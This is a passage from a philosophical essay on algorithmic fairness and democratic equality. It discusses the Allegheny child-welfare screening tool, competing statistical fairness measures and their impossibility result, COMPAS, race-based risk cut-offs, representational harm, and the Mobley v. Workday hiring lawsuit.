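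A design can have effects before anyone decides how to use it, which is a reason to doubt the common view that tools are neutral and only their users can be just or unjust. In the 1970s, disabled Americans pointed out how many buses, buildings and pavements kept them out of public life. Hardly anyone had intended this, and a helpful driver could not make a bus accessible when steps were built into it. Winner partly agrees with the common view, accepting that social and economic forces shape technologies and that blaming the hardware can distract from the people responsible.

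The mechanical tomato harvester shows how far such effects can reach. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s, and it cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs to mechanisation. Winner stresses that nobody planned this. The example is good evidence that a machine can shift power without anyone meaning harm, but weaker evidence that the researchers could have built an equally productive harvester for small farms. The claim that a technology could have been different is harder to defend when the alternative costs more or works less well, as when a fairer version of a hiring system makes worse predictions.

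Winner compares new technologies to acts of legislation, because both set terms that people may have to live with for generations. The freedom to choose is greatest when a technology is new, and shrinks as people invest money in it and form habits around it. Richard Sclove, in *Democracy and Technology* (1995), concluded that technologies are part of the structure of society, so citizens entitled to help decide that structure are also entitled to a say in technology. Simons (2021), in *Algorithms for the People*, the doctoral dissertation behind his book of the same name, extends this reasoning to machine learning. He asks what a healthy democracy requires of the way people govern technology, rather than what technology does to democracy.

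### Private products and shared duties

A company might accept all this and still say that its product is its own business, since it isn't the state and customers who dislike its software can buy something else. Gabriel considers a form of this complaint. He follows Winner in thinking that citizens should have a chance to influence any technology whose impact is large enough, and this might leave people too little room to experiment with projects of their own. He answers that people are freer when the practices that could interfere with their lives are properly regulated, so freedom does not depend on keeping the demand for justification as narrow as possible. That is a good answer to a company that controls most of a country's internet searches. It is less convincing for two students planning a new app, who might never start if they first had to justify it to the public.

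Simons and Frankel avoid this difficulty by making an institution's duties depend on its role rather than on whether it is public or private. They begin with "basic interests", such as security, nutrition, health and education, which people need to live as normal adults in a democracy. The more important a good is to these interests, the stricter the duties of whoever controls access to it. A private firm that matches people with vacant flats would have strict duties, while a website that recommends furniture might have hardly any. This also fills the gap in the bridging argument. A bakery doesn't owe children an education, but a firm whose software decides which children get school places has taken control of something citizens owe one another.

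Simons's standard is political equality, which requires that all citizens be able to take part in public life as equals. It overlaps with Anderson's standard but is narrower, covering less of the private economy. Simons and Frankel write that a refusal to sell wedding cakes to gay couples may be an egregious wrong, but doesn't obviously threaten political equality. For Anderson, if shops turn a group away because of its identity, its members have second-class citizenship, whether or not they vote less as a result. The two standards would therefore sometimes lead to different judgments about an online shop's software.

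In an article on the Blog of the APA, Lechterman argues that when citizens already control the basic structure on fair terms, private firms need only avoid replacing or bypassing that control. He suggests that a company breaks this rule if it launches its own currency in a country with a legitimate monetary policy. When democratic institutions are weak or absent, however, firms have three further duties.

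The first is not to exploit the weakness. A firm exploits it by using its wealth to defeat regulation, or by providing essential infrastructure and shutting people out on arbitrary grounds. The second is to help bring about legitimate democratic control. If carmakers end up deciding whom a driverless car should endanger in a crash, they should treat that power as temporary and hand it to a public body, or encourage the creation of one. The third is for firms to accept democratic constraints on their own conduct, for example by giving workers, customers and affected outsiders more say, or by adopting content rules that they can justify publicly and that users can contest.

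These duties show how a firm can acquire public responsibilities without becoming part of the state, which answers the claim that products are purely private choices. It is hard, though, to decide when the duties apply. Lechterman says that this takes judgement about the technology and about how unequal the society is, but the firm will often be the first to judge, and it has an interest in concluding that the country's institutions are healthy. Simons's approach has less of this problem, since it is easier to establish that a company controls access to housing than that a democracy has failed. But Simons relies heavily on new laws and forms of public control, whereas Lechterman gives a firm something to do when parliament hasn't acted.

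### Holding people responsible for systems

Other critics think the argument applies theories of justice to the wrong kind of thing. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects that Rawls designed his principles for the basic structure of society, not for individual actions, so they do not suit researchers' criticisms of a particular piece of software. It also points out that Rawls was doing "ideal theory", which he did not intend as a guide to regulating present conditions.

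Both points are stronger objections to Gabriel than to Anderson, whose theory covers private relationships as well as institutions and starts from real hierarchies rather than an ideal society.

The critics are right that a model by itself can't be just or unjust in the way a person can, because a file of numerical weights has no obligations to anyone. Anderson calls institutional arrangements the primary subject of justice, and Gabriel agrees that the moral properties of an algorithm come from the social system around it. Citizens can therefore apply the standard to the whole arrangement of software, organisation and rules, while the duties fall on the people who could change that arrangement.

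### How much guidance the standard gives

Simons concedes that there is no general rule for applying political equality. In a passage that the philosopher Lily Hu quotes in Boston Review (2024), he writes that it is "political all the way down". What it requires depends on which citizens face threats to their standing and on what the institution does about those threats. People must work this out case by case, and they will disagree.

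The standard settles some questions, even though it can sound too vague to use. Simons and Frankel would have a regulator ask which groups' power a system might affect, and how far the institution using it shapes that power. On those grounds, a regulator can give a system that screens tenants priority over one that recommends sofas, and can reject the defence that a tool is acceptable merely because a private company owns it. Courts apply established legal standards such as "reasonable care", which also have to be worked out in each setting, but they have precedents and the authority to end a dispute. A county official who has to choose a cut-off next month has neither, and she can't decide between 17 and 18 by asking which groups her decision affects.

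### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, illustrates the argument. Since August 2016, the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. State law requires an investigation of the more serious reports. The county may choose whether to investigate the rest, which concern matters such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. The tool scores these discretionary reports, which made up 79% of all reports in 2017, according to the county's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

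According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Its developers analysed nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, using 800 pieces of information from the county's records. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the developers dropped this because people can report a family repeatedly for reasons other than serious abuse.

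The county attaches rules to the scores:

| Score | Further condition | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | At least one child under 16 in the household | Investigate |
| 1–12 | All children aged 7 or over | Do not investigate |
| Any other case | None | No default; staff decide |

When a default applies, the screener sees a "high-risk" or "low-risk" label instead of the number. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. In an early study, they overrode about a quarter of the defaults to investigate. The investigators who later visit the family never see the score.

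The tool fits the premises closely. A family's freedom from unjustified intrusion is part of its members' standing as citizens, and a child welfare agency can take children away. The county has also changed both what the tool predicts and the rules attached to the scores, which shows that the design could be different.

It is harder to say whether the tool meets the standard. The department reviews a study in which Rittenhouse and colleagues examined how the gap between Black and white children changed after the tool arrived. To allow for other changes in the county, they compared this with the gap among reports that the tool doesn't affect. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap in investigation rates fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Among investigated families, the gap in removals fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. Their method assumes that the gaps for the two kinds of report would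 otherwise have moved in parallel. But a separate study of Allegheny also found that the gap in investigation rates was about a third narrower with the tool, and a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, found that the gap was about half as wide.

The results for accuracy are more mixed. Screeners' decisions came to match the two-year risk of removal more closely, but the county's 2019 *Impact Evaluation* found that accuracy may have slightly decreased by one measure. The effect on how many families the county took on for services is also unclear. One study found that this number fell by 20% among the reports that the tool scores, but it fell by a similar amount among the more serious reports, which suggests that something other than the tool was responsible.

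A smaller racial gap at a given score is a gain for democratic equality, because the county treats Black and white families with similar scores more alike, but it doesn't show that the scores themselves are fair. The tool relies on county records, and Gabriel cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's finding that marginalised people give up more data when they claim public benefits, which can then draw further suspicion. The outcome it predicts is a judge's order, which reflects past official decisions as well as danger to the child. On its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county describes the score more loosely, as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience harm.

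The Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises a study in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others discussed such tools. Their reactions were mostly negative. Some feared that the tools would widen surveillance, and some wanted affected families to have more influence over their use. The department replies that these concerns did not appear justified, and notes that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence is a fair answer to the charge that the tool makes racial disparities worse, but it does not address people's wish for a say in how the county uses the tool.

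The dispute has continued outside the research. According to an Associated Press report carried by WESA (2023), several people or groups filed civil rights complaints about the tool after US Justice Department lawyers urged critics to submit their concerns formally. In late October 2026, the county's web page still described the tool as part of its screening process. Alex Jutca became the department's director in September, after serving as interim director since Erin Dalton left in March (WPXI, *New Allegheny County Department of Human Services director named*, 2026).

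### Comparing the tool with human caseworkers

Simons uses the Allegheny tool to argue that machine learning raises the political stakes of decisions by increasing their scale and speed. He imagines the tool replacing a caseworker who has empathy, knows the family's circumstances and has studied the history of racism in American welfare. Hu admires his book but thinks this comparison is unfair. In Boston Review, she asks why anyone should think decisions about poor families mattered less when individual caseworkers made them. Real caseworkers have bad days, low pay and unconscious biases. She cites the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who describes caseworkers searching homes alongside the police, rarely with a warrant. Someone who started from Roberts's account would imagine a very different caseworker and might welcome limits on their discretion. Keeping the old system is as much a political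 choice as adopting a new one, so Hu wants citizens to compare the whole range of systems, human and machine.

The county's evidence supports Hu on the main point. Someone who looked only at the tool's faults would miss the problems that existed before it. The racial gap was larger when screeners worked without any formal assessment tool. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones, though these figures presumably rely on the tool's own measure of risk.

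Simons is still right that software changes something, because a faulty formula affects every case in the county, whereas a prejudiced screener affects only her own cases. The mix-up in OxRec's formulas, for example, affected Dutch probation for years. But faults in software can also be easier to find. The Dutch inspectorate could test every possible combination of answers, which nobody can do with a caseworker. Hu similarly says that algorithms make it easier to audit the systems people already have.

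The word "replaced" can mislead here as well, because humans still make the decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of discussions among caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, who paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on the past and used too little context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it. Something similar happened in Allegheny during the tool's first year, when a fault caused it to display some wrong scores and screeners' decisions fitted the correct scores better than the displayed ones. The useful comparison is therefore between caseworkers with and without a tool, and the difference may be smaller than either its supporters or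 critics expect. Allegheny's defaults, however, probably give the score more influence than it would have as advice alone.

Hu's comparison can also show that a new system is better than the old one without showing that it is good enough. If caseworkers used to investigate poor families far too readily, a tool that cuts the excess investigations by a third is an improvement, but those families may still not stand as equals before the agency. The tool can also be compared with other options, such as hiring more screeners and giving them more time for each call. Some people in the discussion groups proposed giving the money spent on such tools to families, with no screening at all.

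## Equal opportunity in automated decisions

Almost everyone supports equal opportunity, and people often demand it of hiring and lending software. But the phrase has at least four meanings, and a system can satisfy one while failing badly on the others.

### Four meanings of equal opportunity

Suppose a bank uses software to choose trainee analysts. The principle of careers open to talents requires the bank to let anyone apply and to choose by qualifications that matter for the work. The bank satisfies this principle by picking the applicants with the best exam results, even if only expensive schools teach the subject of the exam.

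Rawls's fair equality of opportunity also covers what happened before an exam. A country falls short of it if poorer children who are as talented and willing as others never had a maths teacher. A bank can't correct this by choosing applicants more carefully.

Computer scientists use "equality of opportunity" in a much narrower sense, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced in 2016. Their measure considers only people who are qualified, and it requires the software to select the same share of them in every group. This share is called the true positive rate. Despite the name, a bank could meet this requirement in a country that barely educates its poor, as long as it approved the few qualified poor applicants at the same rate as qualified applicants from other groups.

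Anderson's theory concerns access to what people need to stand as equals, including education and a free choice of occupation. It gives nobody a right to be an analyst, or even an equal chance of becoming one, but the applicants whom the bank was right to reject are still owed an education and some decent way to earn a living. Zhang's *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022) describes an algorithm that Los Angeles County used to decide which homeless people would get housing. The county did not have enough housing, so some people would go without it no matter how good the ranking was. Zhang points out that even a lottery with equal chances would not satisfy Anderson's standard, because everyone needs somewhere to live.

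*Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, connects ideas like these to statistics. On the narrow view of equal opportunity they describe, similarly qualified people should have similar chances. On the broad view, society should allow people of equal ability and ambition to realise their potential equally well. They prefer a middle view, on which decision-makers discount differences in qualification that come from past injustice. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, pairs each view with a statistical measure. Calibration means a given score indicates the same likelihood in every group, error-rate parity means mistakes are equally common in every group, and demographic parity means the system selects the same share of every group.

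| View | Statistical measure | Philosophical counterpart | Structural inequality | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Calibration | Meritocracy | Not considered | Design of the model |
| Middle | Error-rate parity | Equal distribution of burdens | Acknowledged | Design of the model |
| Broad | Demographic parity | Rawls's fair equality of opportunity | Addressed through reform | Social institutions |

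"Structural inequality" here means lasting disadvantages that laws, norms and habits impose on some groups. The pairings are loose, especially in the bottom row. The bank could come close to demographic parity by choosing applicants at random, but this would not improve any child's schooling. The textbook treats the broad view as applying mainly to institutions such as schools. Error-rate parity also only roughly matches the middle view, because it doesn't adjust people's qualifications for the obstacles they had to overcome.

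### Why the measures conflict

These measures can give different results for the same decisions. Suppose one model screens two groups of 1,000 applicants each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants the model selects | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants the model selects | 100 | 40 |
| True positive rate (share of the qualified whom it selects) | 80% | 80% |
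| Precision (share of its selections who are qualified) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (share of the unqualified whom it selects) | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants whom it selects) | 50% | 20% |

The model passes Hardt, Price and Srebro's test, since it finds 80% of the qualified people in each group. Precision matches too, so an employer can trust a selection from either group equally. But an unqualified applicant in Group A is four times as likely to get through as an unqualified applicant in Group B, and the selection rates are far apart. (Some writers define the false positive rate differently. Zhang and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy use it for the share of positive predictions that are wrong, which is 20% in both groups here.)

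Better engineering could not make all these figures match. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, which statisticians call the base rate. Let *t* be the true positive rate, *f* the false positive rate and *v* the precision. Out of *N* applicants, the model selects *tpN* qualified people and *f*(1 − *p*)*N* unqualified ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both:

*v* = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

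Solving for *f* gives

*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

For Group A, the false positive rate is 0.8 × 1 × 0.25, or 20%. For Group B, it is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 5%. If two groups have the same *t* and the same *v*, only *p*/(1 − *p*) can still differ on the right-hand side, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. The other error rate, the share of qualified people whom the model misses, is 1 − *t*, so precision and both error rates can't all match when base rates differ.

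A model that never selects an unqualified person is an exception, because *v* is then 1 and *f* is zero in both groups. A model that selects no qualified people is also an exception, but it would be useless. If rejected people must also be equally likely to be unqualified in both groups, only a perfect model meets all the requirements. Computer scientists published proofs of this kind in 2016, and the result became known as the impossibility of fairness.

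An employer can choose which figures to equalise, but doing so makes others worse. Raising Group B's false positive rate to 20% while still selecting 80% of its qualified members would mean selecting 160 unqualified people from that group, which would lower its precision to 50%. Raising Group B's selection rate to 50% would mean selecting 500 people from a group with only 200 qualified members.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several other comparisons that philosophers have suggested. Babic and Johnson King compare groups by their ratio of false positives to false negatives, and treat a difference as a sign that the decision-maker cares less about one group. In the example, the ratios are equal, because the model makes 100 errors of each kind in Group A and 40 of each kind in Group B. Lazar and Stone object to models that are less accurate for a disadvantaged group when developers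 could reasonably improve them. But this model classifies 80% of Group A and 92% of Group B correctly. It is more accurate for Group B, which gets fewer jobs, because few of its members are qualified and rejecting most of them is usually correct.

None of these calculations accounts for why one group had 500 qualified applicants and the other had 200. Perhaps Group B's schools never taught the required course. Or perhaps both groups have equally good schools, but an advertisement attracted more unqualified people from Group B. The table and every measure would be the same in both cases, though the two cases would be very different under Rawls's principle. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, adds that a system can satisfy a fairness measure at one moment and only among people who were able to apply. Someone who could not afford the course and never applied isn't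 among the 1,000.

Kong takes a real example from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook. A study of Uber drivers found that women earned less than men, and attributed the gap to experience, driving speed and location rather than to discrimination by customers or the algorithm. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply that these factors need explaining too. Women may leave the platform sooner because customers harass them, be judged more harshly for driving fast, and avoid well-paid routes that feel unsafe. The study could therefore describe Uber's software correctly and still miss most of what is unfair about the gap.

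### The COMPAS dispute

These conflicts became famous through COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. A "positive" prediction from COMPAS is a high-risk label, so a false positive can deprive a person of their freedom. In May 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants with no new arrest within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant a similar probability of reoffending for defendants of either race.

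Both sides' figures were correct. Black defendants had a higher recorded rate of reoffending, and the tool was far from perfect, so if a high-risk label was to be equally reliable for both races, at least one of the error rates had to differ between them.

Some philosophers have since argued that Northpointe's kind of measure is the right one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure that fairness requires. Without it, the same score would mean different things for people from different groups. Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups at once, and that no imperfect tool can be calibrated for all of them. A score that means the same for Black and white defendants may still mean something different for young Black men and older white women.

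Calibration matters to a judge, who needs to know what "high risk" means, but it does little for a defendant who would not have reoffended and was more likely to be detained because of a group he belongs to. Equal false positive rates aren't a reliable sign of fair treatment either. If police began arresting many more Black people who posed almost no risk, the tool would correctly label most of them low-risk, and the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall. The figures would look fairer even though the police were treating Black people worse.

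Zhang points out that biased policing probably inflates arrest figures for Black defendants, so a tool could be well calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate how dangerous these defendants are.

### Green's substantive fairness

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that better data would not solve the problem. A tool that predicted reoffending perfectly would satisfy both ProPublica's and Northpointe's measures, but it would still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because discrimination has left more Black people living in conditions that lead to crime. In the hiring example, a perfect model would select 500 people from Group A and 200 from Group B.

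Green calls the search for the right formula "formal algorithmic fairness" and proposes "substantive algorithmic fairness" instead, drawing partly on Anderson. Under the substantive approach, reformers should start with the social hierarchy behind a disparity and then consider whether software can help reduce it. They can act before the decision, for instance by improving access to education, welfare and housing, all of which reduce crime. They can also reduce the harm a high risk score does. Green reports that several American jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for minor offences and non-violent felonies without an increase in reoffending. A high risk score could also lead to help with housing instead of detention. Software still has uses under this approach, and several states already use it to clear old criminal records faster.

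Green's approach does not remove the mathematical conflict between fairness measures, but the conflict matters less when less depends on the score. This is persuasive for pretrial detention, because a court can release more people without having to detain others in their place. It is harder to apply to hiring, because a bank with fifty trainee posts can hire only fifty applicants, whatever software it uses. Green borrows an answer from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who wants societies to offer many routes to a good life so that no single competition decides too much. That is an attractive aim, but it would take decades to achieve, so it would not help the bank choose this year's trainees.

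Differences in base rates don't always come from oppression. Twenty-year-olds reoffend more often than seventy-year-olds, and few would call that the result of a hierarchy. Green accepts that the ordinary measures may be enough when a disparity neither reflects a social hierarchy nor makes one worse. This makes the approach more useful for deciding which problems need wider reform than for choosing a formula when such reform isn't available.

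### Lowering risk scores for Black defendants

Zhang argues that relational equality requires courts that use pretrial risk scores to lower the scores of Black defendants or, equivalently, to set a higher cut-off for detaining them. She does not defend the tools themselves, and thinks that abolishing pretrial detention may be fairer still.

Suppose a tool has equal error rates across races, wrongly flagging 20% of the defendants of each race who would not have reoffended. Zhang thinks the harm would still be unequal, because many majority-Black neighbourhoods have already lost many people to prison. Each further detention weakens the family and social networks through which others find work, and children suffer when a parent is taken away. Detention also makes it hard in practice to vote and strengthens the public association of Blackness with crime. Zhang calls this "compounding injustice"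 and connects each harm to the capabilities on Anderson's list.

The cut-off for detention is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the harm of a wrongful detention and *b* is the harm of a wrongful release. If the two harms are equal, the cut-off is 50%. If detention does 50% more harm in a neighbourhood that imprisonment has already damaged, *a* is 1.5 times *b* and the cut-off rises to 60%. So if Zhang is right about the harms, even a court that cares only about consequences has a reason to use different cut-offs for different neighbourhoods.

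Lower scores could make the public less safe, because courts will release more people who go on to offend, often in the same neighbourhoods. Zhang replies that detention creates danger too. One study found that people detained for at least three days were more likely to be arrested later, even after allowing for their initial risk. Green cites research by Dobbie and colleagues in which the short-term and long-term effects of detention on crime cancelled out. Zhang adds that in Washington, D.C., only 1% of released defendants committed a violent offence before trial. She would limit the adjustment if it made a community noticeably less safe, and leave the final balance to local democratic decisions. Her answer is reasonable for shoplifting cases but much weaker for defendants whom the tool marks as likely to be violent.

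The proposal faces a serious legal difficulty. American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a trait such as race) from disparate impact (using a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others). Green wrote in 2022 that an explicitly higher risk threshold for Black defendants would in many cases be unlawful disparate treatment. Zhang considers it unclear whether the law requires pretrial tools to ignore race, but defends the proposal on grounds of justice rather than current law.

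Setting different cut-offs by race also faces a moral objection. Suppose a court detains Black defendants above a 60% risk and white defendants above 50%. If a Black man and a white man have the same record and a 55% risk, the court would release the Black man and detain the white man. On Anderson's own test, the court should be able to justify this to the man it detains. It could tell him that detention does less damage where he comes from, but this would be false if he grew up a few streets from the other defendant, in a neighbourhood that has lost just as many people to prison.

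Much of Zhang's evidence supports adjusting scores by neighbourhood rather than by race. Zhang partly accepts this, noting that the details should depend on each city's incarceration rates and that the argument may apply to other communities. Stigma is different because it can also affect a Black defendant from a wealthy suburb. It is a real harm, but nobody has shown how many points a risk score should change to account for it.

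Courts could avoid the problem by raising the cut-off for everyone. At 60%, both men would be released. The change would probably also help a larger share of Black defendants, since tools like COMPAS label them high-risk more often, yet the cut-off would not depend on race. It would not fully correct for compounding injustice, but it would achieve much of what Zhang wants, and a court could explain it to everyone it affects.

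### Representational harm

Kong's complaint about the usual measures is that they miss harms in which nobody loses a job, a loan or their liberty. The researcher Kate Crawford distinguished these in 2017. An allocative harm withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, while a representational harm reinforces a group's lower place in society. Kong describes four overlapping kinds:

- **Stereotyping.** Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she". When users translated "she is a doctor" and "he is a nurse" into Turkish and back, translation engines often returned a male doctor and a female nurse.
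- **Demeaning.** Kong's team asked South Korean language models for a story about an unsolved murder involving a Pakistani and a Canadian. The models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit.
- **Erasure.** Face-recognition systems have performed poorly on Black women's faces.
- **Reifying identities.** Airport body scanners that recognise only male and female bodies often trigger alerts, and extra searches, for non-binary travellers.

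Kong argues that unequal shares can't explain what is wrong in these cases. Kong rejects the reply that respect is a good like any other, which societies should distribute equally, because respect exists between people and can't be divided. Treating the problem as one of shares also leads developers to strange remedies. If an image generator depicts "illegal immigrants" as poor South Asian women, replacing half of them with rich white men distorts reality and does little for South Asian women.

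Kong's argument is convincing about what is wrong but less helpful about what to build. Most chief executives are men, and Kong holds that an image generator that shows them as men can do harm even when it is accurate, because it reinforces the expectation that men should lead. Kong also holds that an equal mix of men and women is not enough. A developer could reasonably ask what the generator should draw instead, and a theory of equal standing may not provide a general answer.

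Kong also thinks fairness needs a separate principle of equal distribution, because people who care only about relations may neglect jobs and money. That may be right as a warning about how people behave, but it is a weak criticism of Anderson, whose list already includes education, work and fair pay. Relational and distributive harms are also connected. If pictures of male executives discourage girls from seeking executive jobs, fewer women will apply, and a hiring tool that treats every applicant fairly will still select fewer women.

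### A fair rule in an unequal market

Benjamin Fish and Luke Stark (2022) make a similar argument with game theory in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*. They imagine a firm that needs a worker and a candidate who needs a job. The firm offers a wage *w* between 0 and 3. If the candidate accepts, she gets *w* − 1 and the firm gets 2 − *w*, so a wage of 1.5 leaves each with 0.5, and a wage below 1 leaves her with a loss. If she refuses, each gets whatever the rest of the market offers.

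Now suppose the candidate and the firm both believe that nobody else would pay her more than 0.8, and the firm believes that hiring someone else would cost it at least that much. The firm offers 0.8 and she accepts, ending up with −0.2 while the firm gets 1.2. Other firms might in fact have paid her 1.5, but because she accepts, neither side finds out, and neither has a reason to change its beliefs. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each side is right about everything it observes but may be wrong about what would have happened otherwise. If both had believed that she could earn 1.5 elsewhere, the firm could have paid her 1.5.

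A hiring outcome can be unfair even if the firm is not prejudiced and the candidate is as productive as others. A firm that offers everyone a wage of 0.8 satisfies demographic parity and equal error rates because it treats all groups alike, but it leaves all candidates equally badly off. Fish and Stark call an outcome "blatantly unfair" if one side gains nothing or loses when another equilibrium would have left both sides with a gain. They also show that the same wage rule can be part of a harmless outcome if candidates know their real options and can refuse, so an auditor who examined only the firm's software could not tell the unfair outcome from the harmless one.

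This example shows that the usual measures can miss an unequal relationship, but the definition of blatant unfairness catches only extreme cases. A wage of 1.01 would not count as blatantly unfair, though the firm would keep 0.99 of the gain and the candidate only 0.01. Someone who cares about distribution could also say that the example is about low pay rather than low standing, and Fish and Stark accept that their definition covers both. The case is relational because the candidate cannot bargain. She takes the bad offer because she believes she has no alternative, and better information about wages might help her more than a fairer algorithm.

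Her belief can also come true, because if every firm thinks she has no alternatives, each will offer her little and she will have no better offer to take.

### When many employers use the same model

Shared software could produce a similar result even if no one held any belief about the candidate. The model in the worked example misses 20% of the qualified people in each group. Suppose ten employers use ten different models that each have this error rate and make mistakes independently. The chance that all ten miss the same qualified person is 0.2 to the power of ten, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use one model that always gives her the same result, the chance is 20%. They would then all reject the same 140 of the 700 qualified applicants in the two groups.

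A person whom one firm wrongly rejects can apply to another, but a person whom every firm wrongly rejects may have no way into her occupation. Each employer could audit its own decisions and get the same fairness figures in both situations. If ten firms wrongly reject her, she can object under the principle of careers open to talents that each made a mistake. Under democratic equality, she can also object that she has lost effective access to work for which she is qualified. As Naudts points out, a job also opens up many other opportunities, so a hiring tool affects much more than employment.

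Bommasani and Bana's study of one vendor suggests that real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. Even a partial overlap matters because so many employers use these tools. Numerous surveys have found that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Few applicants have sued, perhaps because many don't know when an employer has used such a tool.

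The main exception is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, filed in February 2023 over more than a hundred job rejections. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. The plaintiffs argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce old biases, and that details such as Mobley's degree from Morehouse College could have revealed his race. Workday denies this and says its tools consider only job qualifications.

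A long run of rejections is, by itself, weak evidence that software caused them. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, roughly one for every thirteen applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about 45% of people who applied ten times would get no offer. To show that the software is responsible, the plaintiffs need evidence that it scored applicants and that its scores affected the outcome.

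The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the case to continue on a theory of disparate impact. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can apply even to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

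The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, the court preliminarily approved a collective age discrimination claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Judge Lin will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

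Workday's arguments are directly relevant to the idea of a shared model. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, but the company says the three features at issue came from two different developers, were trained on different data, and work only when a customer switches them on and configures them. It says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that did not use a challenged feature as from the 112 that did.

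If that comparison is accurate, it weakens the claim that the features caused these particular rejections. But it rests on the plaintiffs' accounts rather than a controlled study, and the court has not yet ruled on it. A proper test would compare similar applicants at employers with and without each feature, and count how often the same people are rejected everywhere. The data Workday has handed over do not include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age.

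Workday also calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", because its customers decide whom to reject. This may prove a good legal defence, but it is less satisfactory under democratic equality, since each employer can truthfully say that it rejected someone for only one job. If a vendor's scores close off an occupation to a qualified person, no single employer has done it, and the vendor is the only company in a position to notice.

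## Deliberation and equal opportunity for political influence

A job applicant whom every employer's software rejects can still ask her fellow citizens to change the law. She has one vote, as does the head of the company that made the software. But she also needs someone to put hiring software on the political agenda, and she needs people in power to listen to her and respond. If ministers meet the company every month and never reply to her letters, an equal vote gives her little influence over the law.

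Democratic equality therefore applies to the discussion before a vote as well as to the vote itself. Philosophers call this discussion deliberation when people decide together by exchanging reasons and are open to changing their minds. Moscrop and Warren point out in *When is Deliberation Democratic?* that deliberation isn't always democratic. Rawls considered the US Supreme Court an outstanding deliberative body, but citizens have little control over it. Voting, on the other hand, is democratic even if nobody exchanges reasons.

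### Reasoning as equals

In 1989, the American philosopher Joshua Cohen set out an influential ideal of deliberation that includes two kinds of equality. *Equal Opportunity and Good Democratic Outcomes* (Méndez, 2014) quotes his account. Participants are formally equal when the rules give each of them the same voice. They are substantively equal when "the existing distribution of power and resources does not shape their chances to contribute". A parliament in which every member may speak for ten minutes has formal equality, but it lacks substantive equality if the public hears only the speeches of members who own newspapers.

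Cohen also quotes the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote that in ideal conditions "no force except that of the better argument is exercised". A speaker may win because her reasons are good, but not because she can sack people who disagree with her. Peter's *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma* summarises a later essay in which Cohen adds that participants must justify their views to one another and appeal to a common good rather than private interests.

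Anderson puts more weight on how people treat a speaker. In her view, people relate as equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other can accept, and when they take it for granted that they will consult each other. This might seem to oblige everyone to listen for ever to people who are dishonest or obsessed. Anderson replies in a footnote with three rules:

1. Everyone gets the benefit of the doubt at first.
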